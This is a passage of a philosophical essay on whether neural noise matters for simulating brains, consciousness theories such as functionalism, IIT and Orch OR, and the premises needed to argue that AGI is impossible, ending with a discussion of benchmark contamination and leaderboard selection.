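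A perfect match can't be necessary, because the probabilities in the woman's own table change a little whenever she learns something or sleeps badly. A functionalist who required identical probabilities would have to say that she runs a new program every day.

Chalmers requires more structure than a single table. The system must have separate parts, each with its own state, that affect one another in the right pattern. The philosopher Frances Egan notes that this account also covers probabilistic machines "with minor tweaking". So a functionalist of this kind can accept a noisy simulation, provided it matches the probabilities of the brain's internal states as well as those of its behaviour.

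Defining the program by its probabilities creates a puzzle. Suppose someone altered the woman's brain so that she was certain to order coffee this morning, and she then did so with her neurons firing exactly as they would have without the alteration. Her table of probabilities would be different, even though the same things happened in her brain. It seems odd that an unused 30% chance of tea could affect how the coffee tasted. Campero and colleagues describe a general form of this objection, due to Tim Maudlin and Colin Klein, that which computation a system performs depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, whereas experience presumably depends only on what it actually does. Anaesthetics, for example, presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by removing possibilities that the brain wasn't going to use.

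Functionalists can't leave out the unused possibilities, because these distinguish a brain from a recording of one. Perhaps a system needs only roughly the right table of probabilities, so that changing one of them makes no difference. That seems reasonable, but nobody has worked out how close the match must be.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a more permissive view, on which two brains have the same mental properties if their motor neurons depend in the same way on their sensory neurons, whatever happens in between. The standard test case is "Blockhead", a system that looks up each response in an enormous set of spreadsheets. To imitate a noisy brain, Blockhead would need several responses in each row, with a probability for each, and would choose among them at random. On Pelczar's view, this system has a mind like that of the person whose brain it imitates.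 Most functionalists deny this, because the system has nothing like a brain's internal organisation.

### Theories on which the hardware matters

Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical system. Roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another's past and future states in ways they could not if the system were divided. IIT measures this with a number, Φ, which is zero for a system in which signals travel only forward, without loops. Campero and colleagues point out that a system without loops can imitate the input and output of one with loops, so IIT implies that an unconscious system could show any behaviour.

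They reproduce an example with three networks of three units each. All three networks count incoming pulses and give an output at the eighth. They also step through their eight overall states in the same order, so a list of those states would not distinguish them. But their units are connected differently. One network has a rich causal structure and a high Φ, the next has a simpler structure and a lower Φ, and the last splits into two separate systems.

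IIT does make noise relevant, but only noise in the physical parts. In the 2023 version of the theory, the strength with which one state brings about another is

p · log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of the second state given the first, and q is its average probability over all the states that might have come before. If a unit always copies its neighbour, p is 1 and q is 0.5, so the strength is 1. If it copies correctly 90% of the time, the strength falls to 0.76, and if it ignores its neighbour, to zero. Unreliable synapses thus weaken the causal links in a real brain. A program that simulates those synapses runs on transistors that almost never fail, and on IIT it is the transistors and their wiring that count. Making the simulated noise more realistic would hardly change the computer's Φ. A machine built from physically noisy parts and wired like a brain might have a high Φ, even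 if its behaviour were a poorer match.

Biological naturalism ties consciousness to living matter or to its particular causal powers. Searle argued that a simulated brain no more thinks than a simulated stomach digests, though he allowed that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on how living things regulate their own bodies. He thinks this regulation runs through every level of biology, so we can't separate the mind from its material the way we separate software from a chip. Ned Block, whom Pelczar quotes, gives a simpler reason for caution: the only systems we can be sure are conscious process information by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

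Noise has little to do with the biological naturalists' argument. A simulation that matched the brain's probabilities exactly would still not be alive. And if a drug doubled the rate at which the woman's synapses failed, she might be confused, but biological naturalists would have no reason to call her unconscious.

On Penrose's view, the randomness of synapses doesn't matter for consciousness either, but the collapse of quantum superpositions does. In Orch OR, each collapse is a moment of experience, and some non-computable rule determines its outcome. A program that replaced each collapse with a random number would lose both the rule and the experience. It would lack the experience even if the numbers happened to match every outcome, because drawing a number is not a collapse. Penrose also thinks the program would eventually behave differently from a person, because it couldn't do mathematics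 as people do. One can accept either claim without the other. If the Gödel argument fails, as it seems to, collapses could still be necessary for experience without affecting anyone's abilities.

### Replacing noisy neurons with chips

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) presents the best-known argument that hardware does not matter for consciousness. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee.) Suppose that a silicon copy of the woman's brain would have no experience. A surgeon could turn her into such a copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did, so her behaviour would never change. It is hard to believe that replacing one particular neuron would end her experience, so it would have to fade. Halfway through, she would have only a faint experience of her coffee while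 sincerely insisting that it tasted as strong as ever. Chalmers considers it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that the silicon copy would be conscious.

The original argument compares systems that go through corresponding states at corresponding times, but a noisy neuron and its replacement won't reliably do this. Suppose a neuron fires in response to a certain input with probability 0.3, and the chip that replaces it fires with the same probability, but independently. Like the perfect copy that chose between two options, the chip will do what the neuron would have done only 58% of the time. After a few replacements, nobody can say that the woman behaves exactly as she would have without the surgery.

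But the argument only needs her judgements about her own experience to be no less reliable than before. If there was a 99% chance that she would say her coffee tasted normal, there is still a 99% chance when half her brain is silicon. The half-silicon brain produces each sequence of firing with the same probability as the original would have. So it is just as implausible as before that her experience has faded without her noticing.

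The chips have to match the neurons' joint probabilities, including any correlations in their noise. Tiny errors can also add up across 86 billion chips and might change what the woman says about her coffee, in which case Chalmers's argument would no longer apply.

Chalmers also argues that the silicon copy would have the same experience as the original, but this argument needs more revision to allow for noise. The surgeon installs a silicon duplicate of one of the woman's brain circuits, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. If silicon gave her a different experience of colour, for example, flipping the switch back and forth would make a red cup seem to "dance" between red and blue while she noticed nothing. With noise, the two circuits would soon behave differently even if they received the same input, much as two runs of the simulated rat cortex did. Flipping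 the switch might then make the woman jump from one train of thought to another, and she might well notice.

The surgeon could fix this by copying the exact state of the active circuit into the other one just before each flip, or by recording which synapses release so that the chips can use the same random events as the neurons. Either way, the flip would affect her behaviour no more than ordinary noise does.

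The argument is still weaker against small differences if the brain is noisy. The woman's experience presumably varies slightly all the time as her synapses succeed or fail to transmit signals. If the switch changed the shade she sees in the cup by less than that, she could easily miss it, and her mistake would not be strange. The argument remains strong against large differences, such as the cup turning from red to blue or experience fading to nothing.

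Some philosophers think she could also overlook a large change in her experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, imagines that the signal from the back of the brain to the front stays exactly the same. He argues that it would then not be absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. One of his readers defends Chalmers on the grounds that Chalmers called such ignorance implausible, not contradictory. If neurons are noisy, the signal's probabilities would stay the same but the signal itself could vary, which does not affect this disagreement.

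Others doubt that the chips could exist. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle could hold even if the laws of nature allow only systems made of neurons, glia and similar cells to be conscious. Everything with the right organisation would then be conscious, but a computer might never have that organisation. Mogensen's own answer to the argument assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, and he calls his reliance on this assumption the answer's greatest weakness.

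### Could the source of the random numbers affect experience?

Each chip could take its random numbers from electrical noise or from a pseudo-random generator. No practical test of the woman's behaviour would tell the two apart if the generator were good enough for cryptography. A mind running on a fixed list of numbers might still seem mechanical, and seem to lack something that a truly random one has.

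For functionalists, the answer depends on where they draw the boundary of the program. One can write the rule for a simulated neuron as

next state = f(present state, input, random number)

The function f is the same whether the random number comes from a deterministic generator or from a radioactive atom. If the program is only f, the source of the numbers is outside it, just as the weather is outside a person's mind even though it affects her thoughts. If the program includes the generator, the whole system is deterministic and strictly differs from a probabilistic one. But this would be a strange reason to deny it consciousness, since the neurons would still respond to each other and to the outside world in the same way.

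A variant of the replacement argument supports drawing the boundary around f. Suppose one chip collects random digits from a physical source and uses them at once, while another collects them in the same way but stores them overnight before using them. By the time the second chip uses its digits, they are as fixed as those of any generator. If experience required real randomness, storing the digits overnight would have to remove the experience. It is hard to see how the delay could matter, since every simulated neuron could go through exactly the same states in both cases.

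This doesn't prove that the source makes no difference, because the woman would report the same experience with either source even if the source mattered. But in that case, nothing anyone said about their experience could be evidence of the difference. IIT and Orch OR can consistently hold that the physical source matters, because both make consciousness depend on the hardware for reasons unrelated to how random the numbers look.

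### McLean's two versions of functionalism

*Two flavors of computational functionalism*, one of a series of posts by Euan McLean (2024), separates two claims that functionalists make about simulated brains. Theoretical computational functionalism is the claim that a simulation perfect down to the atoms would produce the conscious experience of the brain it copied. Practical computational functionalism is the same claim about a simplified simulation that runs in real time on an ordinary computer small enough to fit on Earth.

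The difference matters because the atomic simulation is infeasible. McLean estimates that each time step would take about 10⁷⁵ operations, even with approximate methods. Mind uploading therefore depends on the practical claim. McLean thinks Chalmers's argument does too, because a chip that had to simulate every molecule of a neuron would never fit inside a skull.

McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the practical claim is probably false. The claim requires a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, whose future states can be predicted without lower-level details, and that contains everything about the brain's experience. McLean calls the second condition "causal closure"; it is close to statistical closure. McLean doubts that any description meets all three conditions.

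Some of the reasons are evolutionary. Computers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain has to run only one mind. The separation also uses more energy. McLean says that chips whose hardware is more closely fitted to their task can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. And evolution adds each feature quickly, through small changes throughout the existing design, which leaves everything dependent on everything else. The other reasons come from neuroscience, particularly Cao's work on the many ways ATP and other chemicals affect neural firing. Each effect that a modeller adds to the description turns out to depend on further details.

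The evolutionary reasons show only that nothing forced the brain to have a clean software level, so it may still have one that is good enough. A commenter on *Is the mind a program?* objected that the evidence from neuroscience shows only that many mechanisms might matter, and that McLean would need to identify one that plays a major part in the brain's computation. Leaving out ATP, for example, might only remove a source of errors. McLean replied that with so many candidates, at least one probably matters. Another commenter pointed out that by a strict standard even a laptop lacks causal closure, since a loose wire changes what it does. McLean accepted that closure comes in degrees, and said the brain probably has less of it than people expect.

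Commenters on *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, the last post in the series, objected most persistently to the role of noise. One gave the example of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that find approximate answers by taking many random steps. If the exact answer is 8.00, one run might give 7.98 and another 8.01. The random numbers could even come from a wind gauge attached to the computer. Reproducing a run exactly would then require a perfect simulation of the atmosphere, but nobody would say the wind was part of the algorithm. In the same way, the commenter argued, thermal noise may change a person's train of thought without being part of what makes her who she is.

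McLean agreed, and explained that the worry was about systematic signals from lower levels, not noise. Suppose the temperature in the brain varies between 38 and 39 °C. The simulation might work just as well with a constant 38.5 °C. It might need a random temperature in that range, which a program can easily supply. Or the brain might use some detailed pattern in the fluctuations, and then the program would have to simulate the flow of heat. Only the last case would count against the simplified description. This is Sandberg and Bostrom's worry about hidden variables, applied to experience.

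McLean also argues that if a simulation had a different experience from the brain, the program could not have fully specified that experience, so something else, such as the hardware, must contribute. This is a strict standard for explaining experience, because a noisy program alone never specifies a single experience. Two runs on the same computer can lead to different thoughts because the random numbers differ, just as a web browser shows different pages when the user types different addresses. The program together with its inputs and random numbers might still specify the experience completely.

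Another reader complained that the argument is about whether a simulation has the same experience as a particular brain, while the conclusion seemed to be that it has none. McLean replied that the post was only about the same experience, and edited it to make this clearer. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a simulation that missed some effect of ATP would still have experiences. Coffee might just taste slightly different to it than to the woman, as it does to her when she has a cold.

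The condition that the description must contain everything about experience is harder to meet. A description could predict all of a brain's behaviour, with the right probabilities, and still leave out whatever makes the brain conscious. For example, some researchers think that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field. If the field had only a small and random effect on firing, a modeller could replace it with random numbers and the simulation would still be as clever as the brain. But if those researchers are right, it would have no experience.

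McLean's most pressing objection is that whether a system is conscious seems to be an objective fact, while which program it runs seems to depend on how one describes it. Under a sufficiently contrived code, for example, the movements of windblown sand would represent the steps of a test for prime numbers. This objection doesn't depend on the details of brains. McLean says that the problems with computational functionalism changed his mind only a little at first. His confidence in it fell from about 80% to about 30% once he had also examined the arguments for it and found them unconvincing.

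Functionalists can answer part of the objection about the sand by requiring it to match the whole table of probabilities. Anyone can invent a code afterwards that matches the sand to one run of a program, but it is much harder to find a code, fixed in advance, under which the sand would also have given the right responses to every other input with the right probabilities. Putnam later argued that even this is possible if the states can be defined arbitrarily, which is partly why Chalmers requires separate parts that affect one another. Philosophers still disagree about whether this requirement removes the arbitrariness.

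### Copies and personal identity

A copy of the woman would soon think and act differently from her. This can't show that the copy is someone else, because the same would happen if her own brain ran twice from the same state. A better sign of a different person would be a systematic difference, such as missing memories or a much lower chance of keeping a promise.

Matching probabilities are not enough to make two systems one person. Suppose that a woman is perfectly copied in her sleep, and two copies wake up in separate rooms. If one burns her tongue, the other feels nothing. They are two people with equally good claims to be the woman who went to sleep. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that in such cases the question of which one is "really" her may have no answer, and that what matters is whether her memories, character and intentions continue. On that view, both copies give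 her most of what she wants from survival. On the rival view that a person is a particular living body, neither copy is her, however exactly it matches. Noise soon gives the copies different memories, but it doesn't help to decide between these views.

Without independent noise, two computers that run the same simulation with the same pseudo-random numbers and the same input will go through the same states indefinitely. It is unclear whether there are then two experiences or one. Campero and colleagues describe a related case, discussed by Nick Bostrom, in which someone gradually separates a computer into two that run the same program, perhaps with insulation along the middle of every wire or with a randomising device. Computational functionalism seems to imply that one conscious experience turns into two. Bostrom argued that similar methods would produce a fractional number of experiences,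 and some people take this as a reason to reject functionalism.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a way in which physics might matter to identity after all. In a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he started from the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose that a machine could copy a particle in the state "up" and a particle in the state "down". The equations of quantum mechanics then fix what it does to a superposition, a·up + b·down. It produces

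a·(up, up) + b·(down, down)

But two separate copies of the superposition would be

a²·(up, up) + ab·(up, down) + ab·(down, up) + b²·(down, down)

The two results agree only if a or b is zero, in which case there was no superposition to copy.

Aaronson speculated that some quantum states in and around the brain might date from the early universe and that nobody has measured them since. Nobody could know these states or even assign them well-founded probabilities. If chaos in the brain amplified them until they affected a person's choices, nobody could make a perfect copy of that person. A machine could still move the person's quantum states elsewhere by teleportation, but this would destroy the originals, so two copies of the person would never exist at once. This would avoid the puzzle of the two rooms. Unlike Penrose's proposal, Aaronson's doesn't require non-computable physics or a quantum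 computer in the brain.

His proposal would also undermine the standard that a simulation should match the brain's probabilities. If there are no correct probabilities for the woman's choice between coffee and tea, a simulation can't match them. It could still use a reasonable guess, and her friends would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. If nobody could tell from behaviour whether a requirement was met, it needs some other argument, and the argument here is mainly that it would resolve puzzles about copying. There is no evidence that states of this kind affect anyone's choices. The quantum states in a brain also change constantly, so a person could hardly depend on keeping any one of them. Aaronson presented the idea as a speculation worth exploring, and accepted that a machine that could reliably predict individual people would count against it.

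### Objections that would survive a perfect match

Campero and colleagues recently sorted fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers into three levels, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. A perfect match in behaviour would answer only the objections at the level of input and output.

| Level | Objections | Would a perfect behavioural match answer them? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Gödel-style non-computability; chaotic coupling of brain, body and environment; too much computation | Yes |
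| Algorithm | Computer architecture; physical timing; need for analogue processing; unclear notion of representation | No |
| Physical structure | Unused possibilities; IIT; splitting one computer into two; electromagnetic fields; biological complexity; life itself; quantum properties | No |

The framework also grades the objections by strength. Some challenge computational functionalism without ruling out conscious computers. Others concern the difficulty of building the right structure, and six, if correct, would make digital consciousness impossible. Of those six, only non-computability and chaotic coupling concern input and output. The other four are based on IIT, electromagnetic fields, the splitting of computers and the need for analogue processing, so improving a simulation's behaviour would not answer them.

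A simulation that copies the brain's internal steps can answer more objections than one that copies only its behaviour. For example, it could meet an objection about timing by running in real time and updating all its simulated neurons together. A digital approximation finer than the noise should also meet the objection about analogue processing if continuous voltages are only the brain's way of carrying out some function, but no approximation is enough if the continuity itself matters.

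*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) divides the possibilities more finely, into five levels: behaviour, computation, the system's intrinsic causal structure, the organisation of a living organism, and the organism's relation to its environment. It treats material requirements as limits on which systems can have the right organisation at each level. The framework combines a person's confidence that each level is decisive with the evidence that a given system qualifies at that level.

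Simplified, this is a weighted average. Suppose that a neuron-by-neuron simulation on an ordinary computer fully qualifies at the levels of behaviour and computation and fails at the other three. Someone who gives those first two levels 10% and 60% of the weight should be 70% confident that the simulation is conscious. Someone who agrees about every fact of how the simulation works, including its noise, but gives the two levels 5% and 15% should be 20% confident.

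Chandaria and colleagues find the same sensitivity when they apply a more detailed model to current language models. Their illustrative estimates of the probability that these systems can be conscious run from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this is not an established range for the true probability.

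## What it takes to infer that AGI is impossible

Many arguments against AGI start from a claim about the brain, for example that it is random, unpredictable or non-computable. Even if such a claim is true, it implies nothing by itself about what machines can do. To conclude that AGI is impossible, critics need further premises, which they often leave unstated and which tend to be harder to defend than the claim about the brain.

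### Different outputs

One argument is that a simulated brain fails as a simulation because its output differs from the real brain's. This assumes that a simulation must match the brain's output every time to succeed. A noisy brain would not meet that standard even when compared with itself, as in the example where two runs made the same choice only 58% of the time.

A critic could more fairly require that the simulation differ from the brain no more than the brain varies between runs. A real simulation might well fail this test. But to conclude anything about AGI, the critic also has to assume that the difference makes the simulation less able than a person. Two sisters may differ from each other far more than either varies from day to day, yet both are generally intelligent. The critic would therefore have to show that every possible simulation falls below the human range at some intellectual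 task.

### Four premises about non-computability

Suppose that some process in the brain really is non-computable. It still doesn't follow that AGI is impossible unless four more things are true:

1. The non-computable process contributes to intelligence.
2. No computable approximation of its contribution is good enough.
3. No artificial device could use the same physics.
4. No other design could reach the same competence without that process.

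The narrower conclusion that no ordinary computer can be as intelligent as a person doesn't require the premise about artificial devices, but still requires the other three.

The brain might contain a non-computable process that contributes nothing to intelligence. For instance, the process might only affect how quickly neurons age. The Lucas–Penrose argument is the best-known attempt to connect non-computability to something people can do.

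The halting problem illustrates how well a program can approximate a non-computable function. No program can settle every case, but programs can settle many. For example, if a Turing machine returns to an earlier internal state with the same tape contents and head position, it will repeat forever, so a program can report that it never stops. Other programs look for patterns that repeat while moving along the tape.

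In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, used methods like these to settle which Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. There are about 17 trillion such machines, and any that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps. For at least one six-state machine, neither programs nor mathematicians have settled whether it stops, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. To defend the premise about approximations, a critic would have to find a task that people reliably do better than any program could, and nobody has identified one.

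Penrose himself doesn't accept the premise that no artificial device could use the same physics. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he allowed that people might be able to build conscious objects if they discovered what makes a physical object conscious, though these might not be "machines" in today's sense. He thought such objects could have advantages over people, because engineers could design them for the purpose. A critic who agrees that the brain is physical would have to explain why evolution could produce the necessary device from proteins but engineers never could.

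The premise about other designs covers every machine that anyone might ever invent, so it is very hard to prove.

### Nicolelis and the unpredictable brain

Some systems can be simulated even though nobody can predict them. A program that picks six numbers out of 49 at random simulates a lottery perfectly, giving each of the 13,983,816 combinations the same chance, but it doesn't help anyone predict the draw. So the unpredictability of brains doesn't show that they can't be simulated, though people often argue that it does. Unpredictability doesn't even distinguish brains from computers, since programmers routinely write chess programs whose moves they can't foresee.

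The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, known for connecting brains to machines, said in 2013, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." According to *A leading neuroscientist says Kurzweil’s Singularity isn’t going to happen* (2013), his reason was that the most important features of consciousness result from unpredictable, non-linear interactions among billions of cells. He compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict "because you can't compute it".

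Two years later, Nicolelis told the journalist Kathleen Miles that one can know what people search for online on average, but can't predict the stream of searches second by second. He thus concedes much of what a simulation needs. A program with data on how often people search for each thing, and how one search leads to another, could produce a realistic stream without matching the real one.

In the same interview, Nicolelis described non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically", but a problem can be computable even if it can't be solved analytically, which means finding a formula for the answer. For example, no simple formula gives the future positions of three stars that orbit one another, but a computer can calculate them step by step to any accuracy, given accurate enough starting positions and speeds. Nicolelis is right, however, that the Church–Turing thesis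 was never meant to apply to nature.

Nicolelis also argues that the brain arose from a long series of random events that could never happen again, and that nobody can reverse-engineer something that nobody built. But copying something doesn't require repeating its history. Nobody designed insulin, yet chemists worked out its structure and factories now produce it. A brain is vastly more complicated than insulin, which makes it harder to copy, but he needs a reason why copying it is impossible.

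His 2015 book with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, *The Relativistic Brain*, is more specific about what can't be computed. According to a review by Pacífico and Dantas (2023), Cicurel and Nicolelis regard the brain as partly digital and partly analogue. The analogue part consists of electromagnetic fields, whose origin and effects they consider non-computable. But being continuous doesn't make a field non-computable, and engineers routinely simulate the fields of antennas and motors. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* mentions 23 predictions that could refute the theory. Experiments confirming that the fields influence thought would support the premise that they contribute to intelligence, but wouldn't show that they are non-computable.

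Nicolelis argues that the non-computable part matters for intelligence. He told Miles that computers will never have intuition and that computer-written text would contain no metaphors or irony. Language models now write both, though not always well. He relies mainly on his evolutionary argument to support the premise that engineers can't build a device like the brain. He mostly assumes that no approximation would be good enough and that no other design could have the same abilities.

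### From consciousness to AGI

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue against AGI on the basis of a theory of consciousness. They believe that consciousness belongs to systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living cells do, and that a computation is only an observer's description of a physical process. They discuss AGI briefly at the end, and their argument is roughly:

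1. Consciousness affects what people do.
2. Computation alone does not produce consciousness.
3. So a system that only computes lacks some of the causal powers of a conscious person.
4. So computation alone cannot achieve AGI, meaning the full replication of human intelligence in every domain of life.

Most of the paper defends the claim that computation doesn't produce consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto treat it as possible that consciousness affects behaviour, and leave how it might do so to further research. But even if both claims are true, the conclusion that AGI is impossible follows only if nothing else could have the same effects on behaviour. Different causes often have the same effect. Pain makes a person pull her hand away from a hot pan, and a heat sensor can make a robot do the same, presumably without pain.

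They describe three proposals for how consciousness might act on the brain, of which only Penrose and Hameroff's involves a non-computable rule. In the 1970s the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested that a non-physical mind selects among the possible outcomes at synapses. In a later version, the mind changes the probability that a synapse releases its transmitter. Suppose a woman's intention to order tea raised this probability from 10% to 12% at certain synapses. In a simulation that used 10% throughout, the simulated woman would order tea too rarely. But if the increase followed a rule that researchers could discover, a programmer could include that rule in the simulation, even if a non-physical mind caused the increase.

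In the third proposal, Tom Froese suggests that conscious experience influences behaviour when the physical situation allows several outcomes. Such an influence would prevent a simulation from matching human abilities only if it followed no computable rule and random numbers could not replace it.

Bishop and Nasuto also argue that computation can't act on the world because it is only a description. However, a computer is a physical machine, and the currents in it can move a robot's arm however anyone describes them. Whether those currents can also produce intelligent behaviour is a separate question.

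Bishop and Nasuto find mathematical support in the work of the biologist Robert Rosen. He argued that living things are organised in a closed loop, producing and repairing all the parts that keep them going, and that no mechanism can be organised this way. Aloisius Louie, Rosen's former student, later developed the proof. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language with the same power as Turing machines, and concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. The connection between closure and intelligence is also unclear. Bacteria have closure if any living thing does, and they can't do arithmetic. Bishop and Nasuto would have to show that general intelligence is impossible without closure.

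Their definition of AGI makes their conclusion easier to reach. If AGI has to replicate everything about human intelligence, including anything that consciousness contributes, a system without consciousness might not count as AGI even if it could do every intellectual task as well as a person. It would count under the definition based on ability.

Bishop and Nasuto do not conclude that human-like artificial intelligence is impossible. They allow that a non-biological system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious, so they reject the premise that no artificial device could use the same physics. They also discuss an objection by the philosopher Ron Chrisley, who argues that computation might be part of what makes a machine conscious even if it isn't enough on its own, just as someone can win a Grand Prix in a McLaren although driving one isn't enough to win. They reply, without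 ruling out such a machine, that its physical processes alone would make it conscious, and that "computation" would only be a label for some of those processes.

### Arguments from cost

A critic can accept that the brain is computable but argue that the computation would take too long. For example, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, but claims to prove that learning to imitate it from data is intractable.

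A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second finishes 100² steps almost instantly but needs about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has an unlimited supply of error-free examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example consists of a situation s, described by n binary digits, and something that a person might do in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program A, below a certain length, such that

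Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time.

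Their proof connects this task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. An efficient solution to an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In Hirahara's problem, a source produces strings of binary digits, each paired with a single 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program can always work out the paired digit from the string, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which is true.

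If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could use it to solve Hirahara's problem. They would give it examples from the source and test the resulting program on new ones. The digits would be predictable if the program did clearly better than guessing, and almost certainly unpredictable if it failed to do so in many attempts. But computer scientists strongly believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems like this one have no efficient solution, so Ingenia's method presumably can't exist.

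Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which will fail to behave like a person in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems.

The proof has a serious flaw, which Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. To solve Hirahara's problem, a learning method must work on every source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules. A method that used such structure could learn human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's sources.

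Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can efficiently learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues showed only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. This doesn't make any particular pattern hard to learn, just as the halting problem doesn't make it hard to tell whether a particular program stops.

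Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn them from examples. If human behaviour includes the results of such algorithms, perhaps part of it can't be learned. But people usually need pen and paper to carry them out. Learning may become much easier if the examples include these notes, and without them the task may become unreasonable, like predicting a message in a secret code without seeing the key. Guerzhoy claims only that this kind of proof faces large obstacles, not that AGI is feasible.

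Children are further evidence against a broad reading of the theorem. If thought is computation, a child's brain is a computational system that learns to behave like a person in about twenty years, from a limited number of examples. Evolution gives it a head start, so a machine might not learn as easily. But children show that a system with the right starting point can learn human behaviour, and the proof doesn't rule out giving a machine such a starting point.

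The theorem also concerns how closely a program resembles people, not how capable it is. A program that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers without a mistake would behave unlike any normal person. An AGI could likewise differ from people in countless situations because it performed better.

Arguments that AGI would take too much computation rest on different premises from the four about non-computability. For these arguments to work, the difficulty must arise in the actual task as well as in the worst case, it must be large at the problem sizes that matter, and no other method can reach the same competence with less computation. They are compatible with the argument from brain simulation, which is about what is possible in principle.

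Conclusions about feasibility can also change as methods and computers improve, whereas no such improvement will solve the halting problem. But faster computers alone may not help much. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of n digits, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle inputs only about ten digits longer in the same time.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise the claim that AGI is inevitable and near. To reject that claim, they need only point out that nobody has shown that any feasible method is bound to succeed. They don't have to prove that AGI is infeasible.

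### AGI without copying a brain

An obstacle to simulating brains is an obstacle to AGI only if AGI requires a copy of a brain. The most capable AI systems today are not brain simulations. A language model is a network of highly simplified artificial neurons that learns mainly by predicting text. It doesn't model ion channels or vesicles, and its connections aren't based on a map of real synapses. The abilities of such systems are therefore evidence about whether a different design could match human competence.

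Even critics of machine consciousness such as Bishop and Nasuto accept that language models can reason, translate and compose, and that in many practical settings their output is indistinguishable from that of competent people. They cite a 2026 article by Thomas Griffiths and colleagues on whether neural networks can do what researchers once thought required explicit symbols, such as combining familiar elements in new ways and learning quickly. The article reports that modern networks do these things at levels once thought out of reach. According to Bishop and Nasuto, it also concedes that current language models are not cognitive agents, because they lack perception directed at the world and don't manage their own goals or independently revise their models of the world. These gaps may not be permanent, because developers can fill some of them by connecting a model to cameras, tools and a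 memory.

Landgrebe and Smith object that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do not show general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real faults in open-source software. Reported scores for leading systems were near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using the test. Its researchers had found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, apparently because the solutions were in their training data. They also checked 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

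Seeing the solutions in advance inflates a system's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If nobody could pass those fairly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%.

On SWE-bench Pro, a later test that includes non-public code, leading models solved only about 23% of the problems when it was released in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the problems are also longer and harder, so leaked solutions don't explain the whole difference. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of practical failures, and connect them to the use of AI-generated code. But they also describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output.

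Rankings based on people's preferences can also mislead. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by about ten points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

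This is a good objection to inferring general ability from a single score, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and also that models continue to make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks.

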